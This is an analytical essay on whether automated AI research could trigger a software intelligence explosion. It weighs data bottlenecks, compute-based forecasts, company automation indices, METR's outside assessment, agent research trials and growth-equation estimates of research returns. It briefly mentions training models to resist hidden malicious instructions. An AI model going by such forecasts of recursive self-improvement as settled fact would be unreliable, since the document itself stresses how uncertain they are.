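Several objections concern the period before the explosion. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that much of the data needed to master AI research doesn't exist. Some of it is unwritten knowledge of how to choose experiments or coordinate a large project, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. The ability to learn from fewer examples doesn't help where no examples exist. Reed also expects automated researchers to be particularly weak at inventing new paradigms, but Davidson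 relies on them to do this if current methods can't learn efficiently enough.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement-learning environments for leading AI developers, told the publication Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits the work. One of his projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few people are skilled enough at such attacks to design the tasks. He warned that going too fast would only "produce slop".

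Davidson accepts part of this. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if skills learned in one environment transfer poorly to others. Once AI systems can do the research, he expects the problem to ease, because an AI company can watch its own systems fail at research and build training tasks to fix the failures. This argument applies more strongly to writing code than to judging which research direction will produce results in two years.

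The disagreement is wider for work outside AI companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Davidson replies that a training method may transfer well to new fields even if the networks it produces transfer badly. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Davidson calculates that recording 1,000 people in a job for four months would yield about 300 years of experience, and guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Their developers have needed decades, partly because safety limits how quickly they can test on real roads. A more efficient learning method would require fewer of those tests, but wouldn't make each one faster.

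## Whether more such discoveries would be enough to automate AI research

Better architectures, training methods and data all raise effective compute, and some forecasters have used effective compute to predict when AI systems will be able to do AI research. They estimate how many orders of magnitude separate a known model from an automated researcher, then divide by the number that developers add each year.

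### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known estimate is in the opening chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and likened the change to a preschooler growing into a smart high-school student. He expected larger training runs and better algorithms to add roughly five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. He argued that a second jump of that size could plausibly produce a model that does the work of an AI researcher, and that giving models tools and time to reason would help further.

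Tom Davidson published a more formal model in 2023. His central estimate was that training an AI to do every cognitive task people do would take about $10^{36}$ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s. He assumed that an AI trained with 10,000 times less effective compute could do a fifth of those tasks, so in his model AI speeds up research well before it can do all of the research.

If the distance is $G$ orders of magnitude, and training compute and software efficiency grow by factors of $g_C$ and $g_S$ a year, the time needed is

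$$T = \frac{G}{\log_{10} g_C + \log_{10} g_S}$$

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, which adds 0.62 orders of magnitude annually. Software progress by a factor of 3 a year adds another 0.48, and a factor of 10 adds 1. The table starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so Davidson's figure was 10.7 orders of magnitude higher.

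| Distance from GPT-4 | Growth in training compute | Date at 3 times a year | Date at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Aschenbrenner) | 4.2 times a year | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2026 |
| 10.7 (Davidson) | 4.2 times a year | Late 2032 | Late 2029 |
| 5 (Aschenbrenner) | None | 2033 | 2028 |
| 10.7 (Davidson) | None | 2045 | 2033 |

With compute growing, the faster rate of software progress brings Aschenbrenner's date forward by about 18 months. Replacing Aschenbrenner's distance with Davidson's pushes the date back by three and a half to five years. The distance therefore affects the date more than the yearly rate does, and there is much less evidence for estimates of it.

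One of the dates, spring 2026, has passed, and no AI system could do all of a researcher's work by then. Either software progress was slower than tenfold a year, training compute grew more slowly than its historical rate, or five orders of magnitude were not enough.

If effective compute is growing by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, one discovery beyond the usual rate that matches the transformer's estimated gain of 7.2 times brings the date forward by about nine months. An extra discovery that doubles efficiency, as Chinchilla scaling did for Gopher's budget, brings it forward by about three months. If compute stayed fixed, covering five orders of magnitude would take about six discoveries worth 7.2 times each.

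### The assumption behind the count

The calculation only works if capability keeps rising with effective compute until models can do every part of research. Scaling laws predict loss, but none specifies the loss at which a model can choose a good experiment. Aschenbrenner bases his five orders of magnitude on an analogy with one earlier jump. Davidson uses comparisons with the human brain in his estimate of $10^{36}$ FLOP.

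Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro in June 2026, says the assumption could fail if more compute and data do not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely, because every capability they can measure has so far improved along the same kind of curve.

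Another approach is to extrapolate what models can do rather than effective compute. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. Anthropic cites time horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend since 2024, in which time horizons doubled about every three months, and conclude that by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take a skilled person several months.

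Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to about 1,500 by then, or nine months of full-time work. At the older rate of a doubling every seven months, it would reach 190 hours, or about five weeks. Both estimates cover only well-defined tasks that can be scored. A nine-month project usually involves decisions that these tasks don't test, including whether to abandon it.

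### What the companies report about automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

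Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used AI to rate work that AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in this approach and the lack of a standard method. The rise is too large to dismiss as a small rating error, but a change in what counts as "leading" a task could account for some of it.

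The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speedup it produces. If the 26% refers to working time and AI-led tasks now take no time, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI assistance with the remaining tasks could speed it up further.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026. *Research acceleration* says that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete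 in hours or days. OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher is March 2028.

Other self-reported figures are larger but less informative. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk.

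### An outside look at Anthropic's data

CSET complains that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial exception. METR's researchers had 11 weeks of access to staff and internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

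METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a figure of 1.9 on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers this share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

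Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were still a minor part of the work, though there were signs that they would soon grow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

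This is the best public evidence that AI already speeds up AI development, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models.

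A company's own account can also understate the acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had done so, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

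Nobody has a reliable way to convert individual productivity into overall progress. Anthropic claimed earlier in 2026 that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times what it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own productivity gain at about 12-fold, while METR estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast. That 12-fold gain falls between the two earlier figures, but METR regards the staff's answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

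### Two projects that AI agents could not complete

METR's index and the companies' task measures mostly assess work whose goal is already defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions that left the method and the standard of success open. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data the model was built for.

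For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had rented GPUs, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the papers as reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

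The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious within ten hours. One had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

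The agents also had their own AI reviewing program, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and did not reconsider the underlying approach.

This suggests a way to train better judgement. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its reviews as rewards in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewing program recognises quality or rejects every paper.

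Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software gave similar results, so the failure was not limited to one model. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a known score.

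### What AI systems have discovered so far

AI systems have made real discoveries when the goal is a known score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each new version, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one implementation of FlashAttention about 32% faster. It also made a matrix multiplication routine for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. About 53 successive 1% savings would match FlashAttention's 1.7-fold speed-up of GPT-2 training.

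Anthropic gives each new model the same test: rewrite code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs as fast as possible and still passes fixed checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

The comparison between models is informative, but Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world training gain, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. If the number of operations stayed the same, the original code can't have used more than 2% of the chip's top speed, which is far less than developers' real training code uses.

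In a third result, on training methods, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

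Kirgis and colleagues list several similar searches. Karpathy's Autoresearch repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and keeps the changes that lower the loss or save time. The company Prime Intellect says its agents beat the human baseline in the nanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks, although the 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this.

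AI searches for new architectures have produced less. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) reported 106 successful designs from 1,773 automated experiments, but all were forms of linear attention, an existing family of methods, and the tests used small models. No published architecture discovered by AI has replaced the transformer the way the transformer replaced LSTMs, though a company could be keeping such a discovery secret.

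| Discovery | Found by | Goal | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | People | A better translation system | About 7 times in training compute, on one estimate |
| Chinchilla scaling | People | Lowest loss for a fixed budget | About 2 times in training compute at Gopher's budget |
| FlashAttention | People | Same output in less time | 1.7 times in GPT-2's training time |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix routine | AI | Same output in less time | 1.01 times in Gemini's training time |
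| Claude's training-code test | AI | Same checks passed in less time | 52 times, from inefficient starting code |
| Training a strong model with a weak one | AI | A higher score on a fixed measure | 97% of the possible improvement, against 23% for two people |

Of the three discoveries, FlashAttention is the closest to what AI systems now produce, because a program could have scored every attempt by checking its output and running time. An automated search could also have found the Chinchilla rule by training models of different sizes on the same budget, but someone first had to doubt the earlier published rule and pay for the runs.

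The transformer is a harder case because it required proposing to remove recurrence when most strong translation systems depended on it. But a search that tried and scored a complete transformer would probably have kept it, since in the MIT experiments it was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM even in tiny models.

### Many improvements or a new idea?

Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* that AI could improve itself through engineering, without having to come up with ideas like the transformer. Anthropic makes the same argument and says that Claude is already good at this kind of engineering.

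This seems to contradict the 88% share that the MIT study attributes to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. But the study leaves out most improvements in data and the growth in compute, which took a great deal of engineering. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, developers may also have gained much of that advantage through years of incremental work after 2017. Incremental research can be enough while an earlier breakthrough can still yield gains.

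Favaro and Clark also argue that AI research could accelerate even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. They suppose that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5%, the work could go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. That would be a very large speedup without full automation, but it depends on the human share staying small, and Anthropic says reviewing Claude's code has already become a bottleneck.

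Anthropic's evidence that Claude's judgement is improving is narrower than the headline suggests. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at noticing when research has gone off course, but the test doesn't show that it could replace a researcher who is on the right track.

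Byrnes and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, expect that a different approach will be needed. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their abilities from knowledge people have written down, and can't keep building new knowledge for long without people. He expects a future kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. LeCun says language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, and favours systems that learn to predict how the world behaves.

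LeCun's standard is higher than the argument requires. An automated AI researcher works entirely on a computer and doesn't need to understand the physical world as a person does, so language models could fall short of human-level intelligence and still automate most AI research. Byrnes's objection applies more directly, since research consists of building new knowledge. The agents' result on training a strong model with a weak one is evidence against the strongest form of his claim, because they invented methods and improved them by experiment. However, they worked for only 800 combined hours and had a score to guide them.

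If a new approach is necessary, counts that start from GPT-4 are meaningless, because they depend on the assumption that more effective compute of the present kind would eventually be enough. More discoveries like FlashAttention would make language models cheaper, but would help find the new approach only by letting researchers test more ideas. AI agents could run many of those tests today, but Kirgis and colleagues found that they were quick to abandon an ambitious idea after a weak experiment. The base transformer scored below every rival listed in its 2017 paper on English-to-French translation, so an agent that ran only that test might have dropped it.

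## Whether automated research would speed itself up

If AI systems could do all of AI research, whether by inventing new designs or by incremental engineering, progress would jump. Whether it then kept speeding up would depend on the returns to research, $r$. Most forecasts use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy.

### The growth equation

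$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of software, measured, for example, by how efficiently it uses compute. $L$ is the amount of research labour, $k$ is a constant, and $dA/dt$ is how fast software improves.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder discoveries get as software improves. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $kL^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate for the same number of researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls as software improves whenever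 $\beta$ is above zero.

Automation changes this by making $L$ depend on $A$. If software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then $L = cA$, where $c$ is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as software improves. The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling of six months, that factor is 0.79 at $r = 1.5$ and 1.35 at $r = 0.7$:

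| Doubling | $r = 1.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Tenth | 0.75 months | 6 months | 87 months |
| All ten together | 2.2 years | 5 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings improve software about 1,000-fold, so a modest difference in $r$ determines whether that improvement takes two years or a generation. Feedback still helps when $r$ is below 1. With the same $\beta$ as in the last column, each doubling would take 2.7 times as long as the one before if the number of researchers were fixed, compared with 1.35 times with feedback.

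The assumption that $L$ grows in proportion to $A$ is easiest to defend when software needs less compute to run, because the number of copies then rises in proportion. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training gives a company better researchers instead of more of them. They assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, and call this potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

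### Estimating r from past progress

Forecasters can estimate $r$ from two growth rates. If software and research labour both grow steadily, at rates $g_A$ and $g_L$, then $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ has to stay constant. That requires $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, and so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

If software efficiency doubles every six months while the number of researchers doubles every year, $r$ is 2.

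Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in their 2025 Forethought report. The efficiency doubling times they collected ranged from 25 days, for systems that play the video game Dota, to well over a year, for image recognition. For large language models, the doubling times were eight months for training and 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. They considered eight months too slow, because it leaves out post-training, and 3.6 months too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months and concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research workforce was growing, which puts $r$ above 1. Their evidence from computer science in general supports this less well, since close to half of all classes of algorithms had barely improved over several decades.

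*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of research effort. Chan and colleagues, who rely on these estimates, give the central values as 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so both include values at which progress would fizzle out.

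Counting papers misses the work of people who train models and never publish. It also misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute. They put the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. That gives

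$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate ignores outside research, which OpenAI draws on and which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Including it would raise $r$.

More recent figures give a similar answer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, that the total stock of AI chips grew by a factor of 3.3, and that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. Weighting staff by one-third and compute by two-thirds, research effort grew roughly threefold a year. The value of $r$ then depends almost entirely on which estimate of software progress one believes:

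| Measure of research effort | Software progress per year | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in three fields | Varies by field | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 3 times | 0.96 |
| Staff at leading companies and total AI chips | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Staff at leading companies and total AI chips | 10 times | 2.1 |

Measures that include compute apply when labour and chips grow together. If the stock of chips were fixed, only labour would grow, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1 if experiments need compute as much as their simplest correction implies.

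### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues use the published estimates to project a timetable. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and software would have improved about 360-fold.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on $\lambda$.

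The timetable also leaves out the initial jump. If automation multiplied the research workforce by 1,000 overnight, the equation predicts that progress would immediately be 1,000 times as fast with $\lambda = 1$, or about 32 times as fast with $\lambda = 0.5$. Ho and Whitfill distrust the equation for this reason. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run.

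The evidence is also less independent than it looks from the number of publications. Eth and Davidson co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. Whitfill co-wrote both the Cunningham paper and the 2025 estimates, and Ho wrote or led several of the studies of software progress that all of these publications use.

### Faster progress and misattributed progress

Revisions to the historical record can change $r$ a lot in either direction. The published estimates mostly assume that software improves about threefold a year. In his Epoch AI post, Anson Ho argues that his newer best guess of tenfold should raise $r$ several times over. The steady-growth formula gives a smaller increase. In natural logarithms, a tenfold yearly gain is a growth rate of 2.30 and a threefold gain is 1.10, so $r$ rises by a factor of 2.1 if the assumed growth in research effort stays the same. Ho also suspects that progress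 may have sped up only recently. In that case the faster rate should be compared with the recent, faster growth in research spending, and $r$ would rise by less.

Misattribution has the opposite effect. The formula attributes all measured progress to research effort, so it overstates the contribution of research if some of that progress came from applying more compute to existing discoveries. The gains from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling are the obvious candidates for this error, because they grew with compute budgets.

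A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite the MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues for two rates of progress in pretraining: 2.5 times a year at the frontier, where budgets kept growing, and 1.5 times a year at small scale. Suppose that research effort doubled every year. Then $r$ is the number of times that research alone doubled software efficiency in a year:

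| Measured progress per year | Factor due to growing compute | Factor due to research | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | None | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | None | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 |

At the lower rate of progress, removing the contribution of compute brings $r$ below 1, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. At the higher rate, $r$ would fall to 1 only if compute accounted for a fivefold gain every year. The small-scale rate is only a rough guide to what research achieved, though, because it barely counts discoveries that help mainly on large compute budgets. A company with a fixed stock of chips would still have such a budget.

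Growing compute may also have made discoveries easier to find. Davidson observes that each increase in hardware let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale. They may have found the easiest improvements at each scale and then moved on to the next. On fixed hardware they would have to keep searching at the same scale after the easiest improvements had been found, so he lowers his estimate of $r$ from about 3.

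The problem extends to simulations. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software, and holds compute constant. If some of that software progress depended on growing compute, the simulated progress starts too fast.

Ho concludes that no existing model of an intelligence explosion explicitly treats growing training compute as a source of software progress, so the usual estimates of $r$ could be far too high. Automated researchers might avoid this problem by making discoveries that help a great deal without more compute. He suspects that such discoveries are hard to find, because otherwise people would already have found them. He considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he used to, but doesn't think the obstacles are strong enough to rule it out. He still gives about a 15% chance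 of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in one year.

His verdict is reasonable, but his two corrections are hard to combine because they rest largely on different kinds of evidence. The tenfold yearly gain is estimated largely from benchmark results between 2023 and 2025, when much of the improvement came from better data and post-training, while much of the evidence that gains depend on scale comes from pretraining experiments on older methods. Nobody has measured how much of the tenfold gain would have happened on a constant budget.

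### How strong the feedback is now

The condition $r > 1$ applies once AI does all the research. Until then, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by much less than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, extend the condition to cover this period. They ask whether AI progress could sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or chips, and find that it could if

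$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

An elasticity, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the effect of capabilities on research effort. If research effort grows in proportion to software, their product is 1 and the condition is again $r > 1$.

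If $r$ is 1.4 and doubling software efficiency improves AI assistance enough to raise research effort by 20%, the two elasticities multiply to 0.26. Multiplying that by $r$ gives 0.37, far below the required 1. To reach 1, each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise research effort by 64%.

For their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by around 9%. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold rise, compared with the fourfold rise needed. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

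The 9% is based on AI engineers' reported productivity gains, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. The 15% depends on values such as $r$ that are just as uncertain. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Chan and colleagues go further and treat the same result as a threshold that newer systems are probably approaching.

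METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a one-time doubling can happen whether the feedback is weak or strong. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a pace that kept rising by more than growth in staff and chips could explain.

Even a product above 1 could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of model development more than others. Suppose a training run divides its compute equally between two necessary processes. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making that process 100 times as efficient raises the total to only 1.98, and no further improvement to it can take the total past 2. The spurt ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results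 are easy to check, such as in making code faster, and smaller gains in designing architectures.

The acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might become much better at optimising algorithms, which is enough to sustain the acceleration, without improving as fast at work that has no clear measure of success. Software efficiency would then rise rapidly while the effect on the wider economy lagged behind.

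### Generations of researchers

The growth equation assumes that the workforce improves continuously, but automated researchers improve in steps, when a new model replaces the old one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time between one model and the next, and shows that it matters more than the usual growth models suggest.

In the continuous equation, software reaches infinity at a definite date whenever $r$ is above 1. With $r = 1.5$ and a six-month first doubling, the date is month 29. Ord proves that this can't happen in a loop with distinct generations unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit,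 so software never reaches infinity, however large each generation's gain is.

The difference appears long before infinity. The table uses the same equation, with $r = 1.5$, to compare a workforce that improves continuously with one that improves only every three months, about how long it takes to train a leading model. Software starts at 1 in both cases.

| Month | Continuous improvement | Three-month generations |
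|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 18 | 8.8 |
| 24 | 187 | 28 |
| 27 | 2,700 | 57 |
| 30 | No finite value | 138 |

Progress still accelerates in the last column, where the first generation improves software 1.3-fold and the tenth 2.4-fold. This would count as a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's sense, but after 27 months software has improved about one-fiftieth as much.

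Generations could get shorter, because more efficient training takes less time and companies can update an existing model through post-training instead of starting again. Ord doubts that the time for the whole loop can shrink towards zero, because the fastest parts, such as rewriting the software around a model, do little to make it a better researcher. If the generation time reaches a minimum and each generation improves software by a constant proportion, progress would speed up from its human rate to a much faster steady rate, then level off as room for improvement ran out.

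Ord also argues that measuring $r$ can't confirm or exclude an explosion. The equation raises $A$ to a fixed power, but the real relationship could have a different shape, in which feedback that looks strong over one range weakens later, or feedback that looks weak strengthens. Returns measured over a few years are still evidence about what comes next. He doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is today. He also doesn't find the absence of infinite growth very reassuring, since a steady tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

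### Can a smooth equation describe irregular discoveries?

The equation also treats discovery as a steady flow, which suits some kinds of research better than others. The nanoGPT speedrun comes close. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average of 4.4% each. METR estimated that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of human effort. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, but over dozens of attempts the failures average out. Because 16 hours is an average, we can't tell from it whether later gains took more work than early ones, which is what $\beta$ measures.

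Large discoveries don't average out in the same way. Suppose they arrive at random, one every five years on average at today's pace, and automation makes research ten times as fast. The average wait falls to six months, but there is a 14% chance of waiting more than a year. Small improvements would continue in the meantime, though they would probably get harder to find. One company might make three large discoveries in quick succession and accelerate sharply, while another with the same $r$ stalled.

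Rare discoveries also make $r$ hard to estimate. If most past gains came from about three large discoveries, as the ablations suggest, the estimated rate of such discoveries has a standard error of about 58%. With an estimate of 1.4, the true value of $r$ could then easily be 0.6 or 2.2, even without any error in measuring the gains. The published intervals for $r$ don't include this uncertainty, because Ho and Whitfill had only average rates of software progress and assumed those rates were constant.

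If the stock of chips were fixed, rising budgets would no longer smooth out the gains. The equation might still predict the average of many possible futures, but actual progress could come more in jumps, with little improvement between them.

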